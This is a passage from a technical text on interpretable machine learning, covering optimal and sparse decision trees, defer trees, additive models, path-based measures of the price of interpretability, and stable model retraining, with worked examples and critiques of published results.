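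Numerical features make the search much larger, since every gap between two observed values is a possible threshold. Some earlier programs skipped thresholds between neighbouring cases with the same label. Lin and colleagues show that this can exclude the best tree. On a data set they constructed to demonstrate the problem, skipping these thresholds lowered the highest achievable training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

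*Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) describes a later version of GOSDT that first trains a larger model, a collection of very small trees, and uses it to guess which parts of the search matter. On COMPAS and on credit data from the company FICO, it generally reached a given accuracy sooner than a commercial program for finding optimal trees. The tree it finds is optimal given those guesses, but may not be optimal overall.

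SPLIT, the 2025 program, searches exhaustively near the root and greedily near the leaves. In its simplest form, it tries each possible first split, completes the tree greedily, and compares the finished trees. In the train example, if the first split is on time, the greedy step splits on direction on both sides, and the tree has an error of 10%. Starting with weather gives an error of 45%. One step of lookahead is enough here, but a pattern that appears only after three splits would need two. Babbar and colleagues report that SPLIT is over 100 times faster than the best exact programs, with negligible loss of performance. They consider exact search practical for medium-sized data sets with tens of features and shallow trees.

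### Rule sets and the length of one decision

Rules can be shorter than the equivalent tree because they need not describe every outcome separately. Two rules cover the crowded trains ("morning and into the city", "evening and out of the city") and a default covers the rest, whereas the tree needs four leaves. In a rule *set*, several rules can apply to the same case, so the developer has to decide what happens when their predictions conflict. A rule *list* avoids this by using the first rule that applies. The tenth rule applies only to cases that matched none of the first nine, so a reader has to keep those nine in mind to understand it.

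A rule list with one condition per rule is also a one-sided tree, in which the answer to each question either decides the case or leads to the next question. Trees of the same size can therefore need very different numbers of questions to decide a case. In a balanced tree with eight leaves, every case takes three questions. A one-sided tree with eight leaves takes about two questions on average if half the remaining cases are decided at each question, and about six if only 5% are.

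Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026), in *Falling Trees*, measure the length of decisions directly. Their *decision sparsity* is the average depth of the leaf that a case reaches:

$$\beta(T, D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\text{depth}_T(x)\right].$$

They are mainly interested in high-risk cases, such as hospital patients whom a doctor should see first, so they also compute the average over positive cases alone. A *falling tree* puts high risks near the top. When one answer to a question leads to a leaf and the other leads to more questions, the leaf's risk must be at least as high as that of every leaf reached through those questions. Their program penalizes each question whose answers both lead to further questions, rather than penalizing leaves. A high penalty turns the tree into a rule list.

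One study compared falling trees with trees chosen by error plus a penalty per leaf. On 16 of 22 data sets, positive cases passed through fewer questions in the falling trees, although some of the differences were tiny. The leaf-penalised trees did better on both recidivism data sets, on census income and on FICO's credit data, where positive cases passed through 2.12 questions, compared with 2.92 in the falling trees. The two methods use penalties that measure different things, so these results depend on the size of each penalty.

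Decisions that take fewer questions can be less accurate. On a poisonous mushroom recognition task, falling trees reduced the average number of questions for positive cases from 3.63 to 2.51, but the error rose from 0.7% to 3.0%. On heart disease data, going from falling trees to rule lists cut the average from 3.49 questions to 1.85 and raised the error from 19% to 27%.

Their study of intensive care patients shows another drawback, the accuracy lost by converting measurements into yes-or-no questions beforehand. On a sample with equal numbers of deaths and survivals, falling trees predicted 66% to 71% of outcomes correctly. XGBoost, a program that adds up many trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it, reached 73% with the same yes-or-no features and 78% with the original measurements. Most of the gap came from the conversion, and a better search for trees could not have recovered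 that loss.

### Trees with linear models in the leaves

An ordinary regression tree predicts one constant in each leaf, so it can only approximate a sloped line with a series of steps. In the age data from the earlier sections, one coefficient for height gives a mean squared error of 0.42. If the variables follow a normal distribution, even the best eight-leaf tree that splits only on height has a higher error.

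| Leaves | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 2.04 | 1.01 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

One remedy is to fit a linear model in each leaf. For the age data, a single leaf with both features is then the full model, with an MSE of 0.25. *CLARITree* (Wang, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) minimises the squared error plus a ridge penalty on the coefficients and a penalty for each leaf. It chooses splits with the same kind of lookahead as SPLIT.

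Most of the computation goes into refitting regressions, because every possible threshold needs two, one on each side. When CLARITree moves a threshold past a case, it updates both regressions by removing the case from one and adding it to the other. With $k$ features, an update takes about $k^2$ operations, while solving a regression from scratch takes about $k^3$.

With 20 thresholds per feature, the exact program STreeD finished only about 60% of its runs within ten minutes. On California house prices, with 20,433 cases, it could not prove its tree optimal in 64 hours. CLARITree finished on the same data within ten minutes, and its tree explained 75% of the variance in test data, compared with 70% for the tree STreeD had found in that time. Wang and colleagues report that CLARITree was never more than about one percentage point worse than STreeD on this measure. They give each method's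 best test result over several tree sizes, so all the figures are a little optimistic.

Trees with linear models in their leaves can still be long to read. The penalty on tree size applies only to the number of leaves, and the ridge penalty sets no coefficient to zero, so each leaf keeps a coefficient for every feature. Two of the data sets, on forecasting temperatures, have 21 numerical features, so a tree with four levels of splits can have 16 leaves and a total of 352 coefficients and intercepts. Explaining one forecast takes up to four conditions and 21 products. Using a lasso in each leaf would shorten this, but neighbouring leaves might then use different features for no good reason.

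Small leaves also make regressions unstable. On one data set about cooling buildings, GUIDE, an older method that does not shrink its leaf coefficients, had an average squared error about 200 times that of predicting the mean. A few extreme predictions in a leaf with little data would be enough to cause this.

### When one tree is not enough

Sometimes no small tree predicts well. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) gives an example of predicting household income from survey answers, in which a short tree explains 28% of the variance in new data and a sum of 500 boosted trees explains 55%. But each of the 500 trees has six levels and up to 64 leaves, so writing them all out could take up to 32,000 rules.

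A sum of a few small trees, as in FIGS, is a possible compromise. A reader can follow it by finding one leaf per tree and adding the values. Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, found FIGS less accurate than their own single tree on 13 of 17 data sets. They propose a different compromise, in which a short sequence of trees handles the easier cases and a complex model handles the rest.

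In a *defer tree*, each leaf either makes a prediction or passes the case on. Training works as follows:

1. Fit a complex model, such as XGBoost, to all the cases.
2. Fit a small tree whose leaves can predict or defer. The tree pays for each split, each mistake and each deferred case.
3. Give the deferred cases full weight and the others less, with the weight falling as a case gets further from the deferred region.
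4. Refit the complex model with these weights, and fit another tree to narrow down the deferred region. Stop when the region no longer shrinks.

The weights address a problem with overfitting. A complex model appears most accurate where it has memorised the training data, so a tree that defers based on a comparison with that model will tend to defer there. Keeping nearby cases in the training data gives the next models more to learn from than the deferred cases alone.

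One resulting model for bicycle rentals has two trees with 13 leaves in total. Training took a median of 55 seconds across the data sets. On a yes-or-no version of the California housing data, the single tree was right 88.9% of the time. The sequence matched XGBoost's 91.0% while deferring at most a quarter of the cases to it. With the same limit on the data set labelled Rl, the sequence reached 79.7%, against 82.8% for XGBoost. To get within two points of XGBoost on all 25 data sets, the sequence had to defer around 40% of cases. On a survey of older people's health, the single tree was already as accurate as XGBoost.

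Heile and colleagues used the test cases' features, though not their labels, to choose settings that met the limit on deferrals. They report that deferral rates on training and test data were always close, so using the test features probably made little difference.

Only the decisions deferred to the complex model lose interpretability, and the trees show exactly which loan applicants were deferred. Every other applicant can get an explanation with perfect fidelity, but deferred applicants still need a post hoc explanation. The average deferral rate can be low even if applicants from one neighbourhood or age group are much more likely to be deferred.

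### Additive models

An additive model with pair terms has the form

$$g(\hat{y}) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k) \in P} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k),$$

where each $f_j$ is a shape function and $P$ is a short list of feature pairs. For a numerical target, $g$ usually leaves the prediction unchanged. For a yes-or-no target, it converts a probability $p$ into log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which can take any value.

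The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) builds these functions out of small trees. It begins with every function at zero and takes the features in turn. For each one, it fits a very small tree to the remaining errors, using only that feature, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the feature's function. It goes through the features thousands of times, but all the trees for one feature add up to a single step function, which the program can store as a table.

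The EBM next adds functions for pairs of features, holding the single-feature functions fixed and fitting the remaining errors. For each pair, it makes one cut along each feature, which divides the data into four blocks, and calculates how much a separate constant in each block would reduce the squared error. It ranks the pairs by the largest reduction that any choice of cuts gives, keeps the top few and fits their functions by boosting. The ranking has to be quick because 30 features give 435 possible pairs. On the train data, the single-feature functions for time and direction stay at zero, and the four blocks for that pair recover the whole pattern. The pair's contribution is about +2.2 on the log-odds scale where trains are usually crowded and −2.2 where they are not.

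*An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* uses small neural networks instead of trees, one for each feature and each pair of features. A reader doesn't need to understand the weights of a single-feature network, because a plot of its output against that feature shows everything it computes.

### Reading a shape function

Here is an invented shape function for income in a model of loan default.

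| Yearly income | Contribution to log odds |
|---|---|
| Under 20,000 | +0.7 |
| 20,000 to 40,000 | +0.2 |
| 40,000 to 80,000 | −0.2 |
| Over 80,000 | −0.6 |

The contributions are on the log-odds scale, so the effect of each on the probability depends on the rest. An income under 20,000 raises an applicant's risk to 18% if the baseline and the other contributions add up to a risk of 10%, and to 67% if they add up to 50%. Differences between rows are more informative than the numbers themselves, because programs shift each function so that it averages zero over the training data. A sudden jump in a curve may be real or may come from a handful of cases, so it helps to plot the number of cases underneath.

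Pair terms make an additive model harder to read. If income also appears in a pair with loan size, its effect is its own curve plus a slice of the pair's table that differs for each loan size. The split between the curve and the table is also partly arbitrary unless the program forces the pair's contributions to average zero for each value of either feature.

Correlated features are harder to deal with, because a shape function compares cases whose other features are equal, and such cases may hardly exist. In the age data, the downward slope for weight comes from this comparison, and its size is poorly determined. Lowering the coefficient of height by 0.5 and raising that of weight by 0.5 halves the apparent effect of weight but raises the MSE only from 0.25 to 0.30. If the correlation were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the same change would add just 0.005. Two models that fit well could then have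 quite different curves for weight, even though each curve correctly showed how its model used weight.

An additive model's predictions are hard to follow when it has many features, because each prediction depends on every curve. A tree with 30 features may use only four of them for a given case, but an additive model with 30 functions always adds 30 numbers. A reader can look at just the largest few, but the rest may have a larger combined effect.

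### Making additive models sparse

One way to remove whole functions is to extend the lasso:

$$\min_{f_1, \dots, f_p} \; \text{Loss}(f_1 + \dots + f_p) + \lambda \sum_j \lVert f_j \rVert, \qquad \lVert f_j \rVert = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i f_j(x_{ij})^2}.$$

The penalty grows with the typical size of each function's contribution, and a feature that improves the fit too little gets a function of exactly zero. If every function is linear in a standardised feature, with slope $\beta_j$, then $\lVert f_j \rVert$ equals $|\beta_j|$ and the method is the ordinary lasso. Refitting the chosen functions can undo the shrinkage, as with the relaxed lasso.

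A model with few functions can still have complicated curves. To limit the number of jumps in the curves, the developer can replace each measurement with yes-or-no features such as "income above 20,000" and "income above 40,000", and select among them with the methods for linear models. Each remaining coefficient is one jump in a curve. The scoring systems of the previous section are additive models of this type whose jumps must be whole numbers. The insurance model adds separate penalties for sparsity and for practical requirements such as smooth curves. Developers usually simplify an EBM by limiting the number of pairs and removing weak features before refitting.

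### Signs of the wrong form

Trees and additive models are each inefficient at representing patterns that the other represents easily. In the train data, weather shifts the chance of crowding by the same five percentage points regardless of time and direction. An additive model that already includes the time-and-direction pair needs roughly one more function to represent this, but the tree has to split on weather in all four branches, which doubles its leaves. With ten yes-or-no features that have separate effects, a tree could need 1,024 leaves. A developer can often spot this kind of mismatch in the fitted model or its errors.

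| What the developer sees | Likely reason | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A tree splits on one feature repeatedly, and the predictions rise or fall steadily | The effect is gradual | An additive model, or linear leaves |
| The same subtree appears in several branches | The effects add up | An additive model |
| An additive model's errors are mostly positive for some combinations of two features and mostly negative for others | An interaction is missing | A pair term, or a tree |
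| Pair terms barely help, and boosted trees are still much more accurate | Three or more features interact | A deeper tree, or a sequence of defer trees |
| Linear models in different leaves have nearly the same slopes | The splits only shift the level | One linear model with an added yes-or-no feature |
| Defer trees pass on most of the cases | Small trees fit most of the data poorly | Another simple form, or the full model |

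All these comparisons need held-out data.

A tree that changes with every new sample does not necessarily mean that trees are the wrong form of model. When several trees fit almost equally well, small changes in the data can change which one is chosen, as happens with the choice of features in a linear model. On the COMPAS data, Babbar and colleagues found an average of about 1,250 falling trees within 1% of the best objective, but only one on the census income data. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) describes a fast program that finds nearly all the trees in a Rashomon set (the trees whose objective is close to the best), so a developer can check whether they share their main splits.

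## Ordering a model into a sequence of small steps

Each method so far produces one finished model, whose size is the number of its coefficients, splits or curves. But people usually read a model in steps, taking a regression one coefficient at a time and a tree from the root down. In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas and colleagues base a measure of interpretability on this habit. They break a model into a sequence of small steps and score the sequence by how well every model in it predicts, including the unfinished ones. They develop the measure for linear models in *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models*.

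### Steps and paths

The developer first decides what counts as an *interpretable step*, a change small enough to explain on its own. A step function $\mathcal{S}$ assigns to each model $m$ the set $\mathcal{S}(m)$ of models one step away. An *interpretable path* of length $K$ is a sequence of models $m_1, \dots, m_K$ with

$$m_k \in \mathcal{S}(m_{k-1}) \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K,$$

where $m_0$ is the simplest model available. The table gives natural steps for three kinds of model. One of them, clustering, has no target. It sorts cases into groups, and its cost is the total squared distance from each case to the centre of its group.

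| Kind of model | Starting point | One step | Fewest steps to reach a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | All coefficients zero | Change one coefficient | Number of non-zero coefficients |
| Decision tree | No splits | Split one leaf | Number of splits |
| Clustering | One cluster | Split one cluster in two | Number of clusters, minus one |

Every path has a loss $\mathcal{L}$, which should be lower for paths that are easier to follow. Many paths can end at the same model, and the model's own loss is that of its best path:

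$$\mathcal{L}(m) = \min_{\text{paths ending at } m} \mathcal{L}(m_1, \dots, m_K).$$

The simplest choice of loss is the number of steps, and it reproduces the usual measures of size. A step can make at most one zero coefficient non-zero, so a linear model with five non-zero coefficients needs at least five steps. Five are also enough, because the developer can set each coefficient to its final value in turn. A tree needs one step per split. (For clustering, Bersimas and colleagues give the count as the number of clusters. That is one too many for a path that starts from a single cluster, but it ranks clusterings in the same order.)

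Finding the most accurate model within $K$ steps is then a familiar problem. It is best subset selection for linear models, the search for the best tree of a given size for trees, and standard *k*-means for clusters.

### Equal counts, different paths

Counting a tree's splits does not capture how sensible each split seems. For example, consider two trees that classify 50 iris flowers into two species by petal length and width. Both have three splits and misclassify two flowers, but the first split in one tree already separates the species fairly well, while the first split in the other leaves many errors that later splits repair. Someone who knows flowers would find the first tree's initial split sensible and the second tree's puzzling.

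The age model from the earlier sections has the same problem. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the coefficients of height and weight. All four paths start from (0, 0), where the MSE is 2.04.

| Path | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, height first | (2.12, 0), MSE 1.13 | (2.12, −0.94), MSE 0.25 | |
| Direct, weight first | (0, −0.94), MSE 4.74 | (2.12, −0.94), MSE 0.25 | |
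| Height in two stages | (1.70, 0), MSE 0.60 | (1.70, −0.94), MSE 0.43 | (2.12, −0.94), MSE 0.25 |
| Greedy | (1.27, 0), MSE 0.42 | (1.27, −0.18), MSE 0.39 | |

The two direct paths have the same length and the same final model, but the path that starts with weight passes through a much worse model on the way. The greedy path is the stagewise selection described earlier. Its first model is the best possible with one coefficient, but its second is well short of the full model. (Attribution methods based on Shapley values also have to deal with the order of features, and they average over all orders where this framework picks the best one.)

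### Coherent losses

Bertsimas and colleagues require any reasonable path loss to meet two conditions, which they call *coherence*. They list the cost of each model on the path, $c(m_1), c(m_2), \dots$, and add zeros after the path ends. The cost can be the MSE or the number of errors.

1. If two paths have the same costs, they have the same loss.
2. If one path's cost is no higher than the other's at any step, its loss is no higher either.

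The second condition implies the first, since one can apply it in both directions. It favours the direct path that starts with height over the other direct path. Coherence leaves open whether that path is better than the greedy path, because each has the lower cost at one of the two steps and reasonable people could disagree about which is better.

Because of the zeros, removing the last step from a path never raises its loss. The number of steps is a coherent loss, and so is any sum of the costs with non-negative weights.

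### Weighting early and late steps

To avoid choosing a separate weight for every step, Bersimas and colleagues use a single parameter $\gamma > 0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma(m_1, \dots, m_K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma^k c(m_k).$$

With $\gamma = 1$, all steps count equally, so the loss for the iris trees is the total number of errors along the path. The better tree has a loss of nine, the lowest for any tree of depth two or less that ends with two errors. Seven of the nine errors come from the two unfinished trees.

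A two-step path for the age model can be optimised by hand. Suppose the first step sets the height coefficient to $h$. The best second step sets the weight coefficient to $0.97 - 0.9h$, and the two costs are

$$c(m_1) = 0.42 + (h - 1.27)^2, \qquad c(m_2) = 0.25 + 0.19\,(h - 2.12)^2.$$

The first cost is lowest at the greedy value of 1.27, and the second is lowest at the full model's value of 2.12. The best compromise depends on $\gamma$.

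| $\gamma$ | After step 1 | MSE | After step 2 | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (greedy) | (1.27, 0) | 0.42 | (1.27, −0.18) | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | (1.35, 0) | 0.42 | (1.35, −0.24) | 0.36 |
| 1 | (1.41, 0) | 0.44 | (1.41, −0.30) | 0.35 |
| 10 | (1.83, 0) | 0.73 | (1.83, −0.68) | 0.27 |
| Very large (direct) | (2.12, 0) | 1.13 | (2.12, −0.94) | 0.25 |

With equal weights, the best path has a total cost of 0.78, compared with 0.80 for the greedy path and 1.38 for the direct path. The best path improves on the greedy path by setting the height coefficient slightly too high at first, which raises the cost of the first step by 0.02 and lowers the cost of the second by 0.04.

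As $\gamma$ grows, the loss comes to rank models by the number of steps needed to reach them. Suppose one model takes two steps and another takes three. The longer path's loss contains $\gamma^3 c(m_3)$, while the shorter path's loss contains no power above $\gamma^2$. Costs are positive and bounded, so for large enough $\gamma$ the cubic term exceeds the shorter path's entire loss. If two models take the same number of steps, the highest power of $\gamma$ multiplies the costs of the final models, so the more accurate model has the lower loss.

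As $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero, the first term outweighs all the later ones together. The comparison then follows the greedy rule, under which the path with the better first model is preferred and the second model matters only if the first ones tie. On the age data, the direct path's first model has a loss 0.72 higher than the greedy path's, and its second has a loss 0.14 lower, so the direct path has the lower overall loss only when $\gamma$ exceeds about 5.3.

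The published theorem for small $\gamma$ states only that the difference between the two losses has a limit of at least zero. This is true of any two paths, because both losses approach zero as $\gamma$ does. The proof contains a stronger, more useful result, that the path with the first advantage has the lower loss for every sufficiently small $\gamma$.

The shortest path is not always the best one. With $\gamma = 1$, the path that sets height in two stages has a loss of 0.60 + 0.43 + 0.25 = 1.28, which is less than the direct path's 1.38, although both end at the full model. The extra step lowers the total loss by making the first model much better. The direct path is better when $\gamma$ is above about 1.15.

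### The price of interpretability

With a loss for each model, the *price of interpretability* becomes an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{m} \; c(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}(m) \le \ell.$$

Varying the limit $\ell$ traces a *Pareto front*, the set of models that nobody can improve on one criterion without making the other worse. The price is the accuracy that the developer gives up by moving along this front. Bersimas and colleagues compute it by adding the two criteria together with a weight $\lambda$ on the path loss:

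$$\min_{K \ge 0} \; \min_{m_1, \dots, m_K} \; c(m_K) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma^k c(m_k).$$

On the age data with $\gamma = 1$, the solutions are as follows.

| $\lambda$ | Final model | Steps | Final MSE | Path loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3.9 | (0, 0) | 0 | 2.04 | 0 |
| 0.29 to 3.9 | (1.27, 0) | 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | (1.72, −0.58) | 2 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | (1.85, −0.69) | 2 | 0.26 | 1.01 |
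| Near 0 | (2.12, −0.94) | 3 | 0.25 | 1.28 |

Moving from the full model to the two-step model at $\lambda = 0.2$ raises MSE by only 0.03 and lowers the path loss by 0.38. Simplifying further to height alone raises MSE by another 0.14 and lowers the path loss by another 0.48. A developer with these figures would probably stop at one of these two simpler models, depending on how much the second coefficient bothers the reader.

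The weighted version cannot find every model on the front. As $\lambda$ falls past 0.29, the final MSE of the solution jumps from 0.42 to 0.29, and no value of $\lambda$ gives an MSE in between. The weighted version therefore misses the path in the previous table that ends at (1.41, −0.30), with an MSE of 0.35 and a loss of 0.78, even though no other model is at least as good on both criteria. A developer who wants such a model has to set the limit $\ell$ directly.

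Paths can be any length, but for $\gamma \ge 1$ only finitely many lengths need checking. Each extra step adds at least $\lambda$ times the lowest possible cost, so a long enough path must be worse than stopping at the start. With $\gamma = 1$, no path longer than $c_{\max}/(\lambda c_{\min})$ can be optimal, where $c_{\max}$ and $c_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest costs. For the age data at $\lambda = 0.2$, taking the starting model's MSE as the highest cost gives a bound of about 41 steps, and the best path has two.

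### Computing the best path

For a linear model with up to about ten features and ten steps, a mixed-integer solver can find the best path exactly. It chooses all $K$ coefficient vectors together, requiring each to differ from the previous one in at most one entry. The version for trees fits $K$ trees at once, requiring tree $k$ to have exactly $k$ splits and to keep all the splits of the tree before it.

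For larger problems, Bersimas and colleagues use a local search. They separate the question of which coefficient to change at each step from the question of how much to change it. Once the order of features is fixed, finding the best amounts is an easy convex problem. The search then works on the order:

1. Start with any list of features, one for each step, and compute the best amounts.
2. Pick one step at random, or several.
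3. Try every feature in that position, recomputing all the amounts each time.
4. Keep the list with the lowest loss, and repeat.

With two steps, the age data allow only four possible lists. Their losses at $\gamma = 1$ are 0.78 for height then weight, 0.84 for height twice, 1.94 for weight then height, and 2.21 for weight twice. Suppose the search starts with weight twice. If it begins by changing the first step, it reaches the best list, height then weight, in one change. If it begins by changing the second step, it moves to weight then height, then to height twice, and reaches the best list on the third change.

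Bertsimas and colleagues compared an exact solver with local search on survey data about the prestige of occupations. The data had 100 rows and six features, and with ten steps there were about 60 million possible sequences. The exact solver took 5.1 seconds. Local search that changed one step at a time took 0.004 seconds and came within 0.02% of the optimum. Changing two steps at a time took 0.019 seconds and found the optimum. These timings come from one small problem. Local search offers no guarantee on larger problems, where there is no exact answer to check it against.

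### Updating a model of school test scores

A path can also start from a model that someone already uses. *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* gives the example of predicting average test scores at Californian schools in 1998–99. The existing model uses only the percentage of students who qualify for a subsidised lunch, but the developer now has ten features available. Bertsimas and colleagues set the starting model $m_0$ to the existing model and computed a path to a new one.

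| Step | Change | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Subsidised lunch, −0.87 | 0.122 |
| 1 | Add average district income, +0.23 | 0.122 |
| 2 | Change subsidised lunch to −0.59 | 0.117 |
| 3 | Add share of English learners, −0.18 | 0.099 |
| 4 | Add spending per student, +0.07 | 0.097 |

The best model with all ten features has an error of 0.095, so four small changes achieve most of the possible improvement. The published errors are probably half the MSE. Lunch and test scores both have a variance of 1, so a coefficient of −0.87 should leave an MSE of $1 - 0.87^2 = 0.24$, which is twice the stated figure. If the published errors are half the MSE, the share of variance explained rises from 76% to 81%.

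The first step does not lower the error, to three decimal places. Income and subsidised lunches carry much of the same information, so income helps only after the lunch coefficient has been adjusted to account for it. A greedy method would choose a different first step. In the published comparison, the greedy path does well at first but improves too slowly after that, and the path that sets each coefficient directly to its final value does well only at the end.

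The step that achieves nothing is awkward for the reader, though. Someone explaining the new model would have to introduce income, say that it has not helped yet, and ask the reader to wait for the next change.

### When the number of features is undecided

The framework also suits a developer who has not decided how large the model should be. If the person choosing will pick size $k$ with probability $p_k$, setting the weight on step $k$ to $p_k$ makes the path loss equal to the expected loss of the chosen model. For example, a company may want to divide its customers into between one and ten types. Fitting four clusters from scratch can reshuffle all the customers in the three-cluster model, whereas each step on a path only splits one existing group.

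Bertsimas and colleagues tried this on the bike-sharing data mentioned earlier, which cover 731 days and 18 features. They assumed that every size from one to seven was equally likely, and compared the path with the sequence of models that the lasso selects.

| Features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 0.293 | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.145 |
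| Lasso | 0.289 | 0.146 | 0.143 | 0.128 | 0.121 | 0.114 | 0.107 | 0.150 |

These errors also appear to be half the MSE, which does not affect the comparison. The path is slightly worse than the lasso sequence with one feature and at least as good with every other number of features. The path fixes the coefficient of temperature at 0.56, while in the lasso sequence it goes from 0.65 to 0.55, 0.50, 0.47, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.49. Writing down a path of $K$ models takes $K$ numbers, while a sequence that refits everything takes $K(K+1)/2$, which here means 7 numbers against 28.

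This advantage matters only to someone who wants to see the whole sequence, since a reader who needs just the seven-feature model has seven coefficients to read either way. The averages also measure fit to the training data, so they do not show which sequence would predict new days better.

### What the loss leaves out

The loss $\mathcal{L}_\gamma$ mixes accuracy with ease of reading, which can produce strange rankings. The model that gives every child the average age has an empty path and a loss of zero, however badly it predicts. That seems fair, since it contains nothing to explain. But with $\gamma = 1$, the best model that uses only weight has a loss of 1.10, equal to its MSE, while the model (1.41, −0.30) has a loss of 0.78. The second model would therefore count as more interpretable, although it has two coefficients, takes longer to read and includes a confusing negative sign. The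 ranking reverses at $\gamma = 2$, so a developer who cares about reading effort should check what equal weights imply before accepting them.

Noise in the target causes a related problem. Suppose the recorded ages had extra random error that raised every model's MSE by 1 and left the best coefficients unchanged. With $\gamma = 1$, the three-step path to the full model would have a loss of 4.28, and the direct path one of 3.38. The shorter path would become the better explanation of the same formula, because each additional step would add another 1 to the loss. Subtracting the unavoidable error from every cost would remove this effect, but the developer would have to estimate that error. The subtraction would also break the requirement that costs be positive. If the final model had a cost of zero, reaching it would add nothing to the loss.

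The developer chooses the step function, which matters even more than the weights. Bertsimas and colleagues describe an alternative step that adds one feature and lets all the other coefficients change. With this step, the age path goes from (1.27, 0) to (2.12, −0.94), with MSEs of 0.42 and 0.25. This path starts with the greedy path's first model and ends with the direct path's last, so the conflict between those two paths disappears. However, the reader has to accept that height's coefficient changes from 1.27 to 2.12 when weight is added. For scoring systems, a step might change one item by any whole number of points, or by a single point. The loan scorecard shown earlier, with items worth +3, +2, +1 and −2, takes four steps by the first rule and eight by the second. At the extreme, a developer could define a step that turns any model into any other, and a neural network would then take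 as few steps to explain as a line.

This freedom is deliberate, since different audiences find different changes simple. But it means that two prices of interpretability are comparable only if they use the same steps and the same $\gamma$. A developer can use the framework to work out what follows from a view about which changes are easy to understand, but the framework does not supply that view.

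Finally, the accuracy of the intermediate models serves as a proxy for the reader's understanding. This is reasonable because a badly wrong intermediate model, like the one that predicts lower ages for heavier children, gives the reader a false impression that a later step has to correct. But an accurate intermediate model can also mislead. In the equal-weight path, height's coefficient is 1.41, which is neither its best value when used alone nor its value in the full model. The only reason to choose that number is to prepare for the next step, but a reader could easily mistake it for the effect of height.

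Only an experiment with people can settle whether low-loss paths are easier to follow, and neither of the 2019 papers reports one. Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge the argument that interpretability research needs input from users, and respond by letting users define the steps and weights. An experiment could show different groups different paths to the same final model, then ask everyone to predict the model's output for new cases.

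### Keeping successive versions alike

Models also form sequences when organisations retrain them on new data. Every model in such a sequence is complete and meant for use, and later ones need not be more complex than earlier ones. The aim here is to spare people who have learned how one version works from having to learn a quite different one a few months later.

Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences*, look for models $f_1, \dots, f_B$, one for each of $B$ growing data sets $D_1, \dots, D_B$, that change as little as possible from one to the next:

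$$\min_{f_1, \dots, f_B} \; \sum_{b=1}^{B-1} d(f_b, f_{b+1}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Loss}(f_b, D_b) \le (1 + \alpha)\,\min_{f}\, \text{Loss}(f, D_b) \;\text{ for every } b.$$

The distance $d$ measures how much two models differ, for instance by the squared differences between their coefficients. The tolerance $\alpha$ limits how much worse each model may be than the best one for its data.

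In the earlier example with height and arm span, adding a few children to the data can make arm span a slightly better predictor than height. The best one-feature model then changes from (1.27, 0) to (0, 1.27), a squared distance of 3.2. Keeping height, with a coefficient of 1.26, makes the distance almost zero but raises the MSE by 6%, from about 0.43 to 0.45. The developer can therefore keep height if the tolerance is 0.1 but not if it is 0.05.

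Solving the problem exactly is hard, so Bertsimas and colleagues train a pool of candidate models for each data set, on bootstrap samples so that the models vary. They discard candidates outside the tolerance and link each remaining one to every remaining candidate for the next data set, with the distance $d$ as the length of the link. The most stable sequence is the shortest route from the first pool to the last, which standard algorithms find quickly.

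The experiments used hospital records, yearbook photographs and news headlines, with logistic regression, decision trees, boosted trees and small neural networks. The hospital data covered 168,815 patients, and the task was to predict death or discharge to a hospice. The baseline was a sequence that takes the model that performs best on validation data each time.

| Tolerance $\alpha$ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
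|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reduction in change between versions | 22.4% | 26.7% | 30.3% | 31.2% |
| Average loss of accuracy on later data | 0.43% | 0.16% | 0.64% | 1.93% |

Bertsimas and colleagues summarise this as a 30% gain in stability for a 2% loss of predictive power. The trade-off in the table is better than that, since a tolerance of 0.05 already gives the 30% gain with a 0.64% loss. The 2% comes from the last column, where the neural network on hospital data lost 15%. Without that case, the column's average loss would be about 0.7%. The same case contradicts their statement that the realised loss is always much smaller than the tolerance. So do some cases with smaller losses, such as trees on headlines, which lost 1.29% with a tolerance of 1%. The tolerance applies to the data used for choosing the models, so it cannot guarantee accuracy on later data.

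Boosted trees gained the least, with about 14% less change on average across the three data sets. Bertsimas and colleagues note that such models are more stable to begin with. The gain also depends on how one measures change. When the researchers chose boosted trees for stability on one measure of feature importance and then compared SHAP attributions, the average change between versions fell only from 0.086 to 0.081.

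When new data arrive, the method recomputes the whole sequence, so the next deployed model may not continue the previous sequence. In a test with boosted trees, the new model was closer to its predecessor than under ordinary retraining in eight of ten updates, equally close in one, and further away in one.

A simpler approach is to start the new model from the old one, as in the schools example. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, tested this on three car insurance data sets, each with three targets (how often customers claim, how large the claims are, and the total cost). They measured the change in an additive model by comparing its shape functions before and after an update:

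$$\text{MSS} = \sum_{j} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( f_j^{\text{new}}(x_{ij}) - f_j^{\text{old}}(x_{ij}) \right)^2,$$

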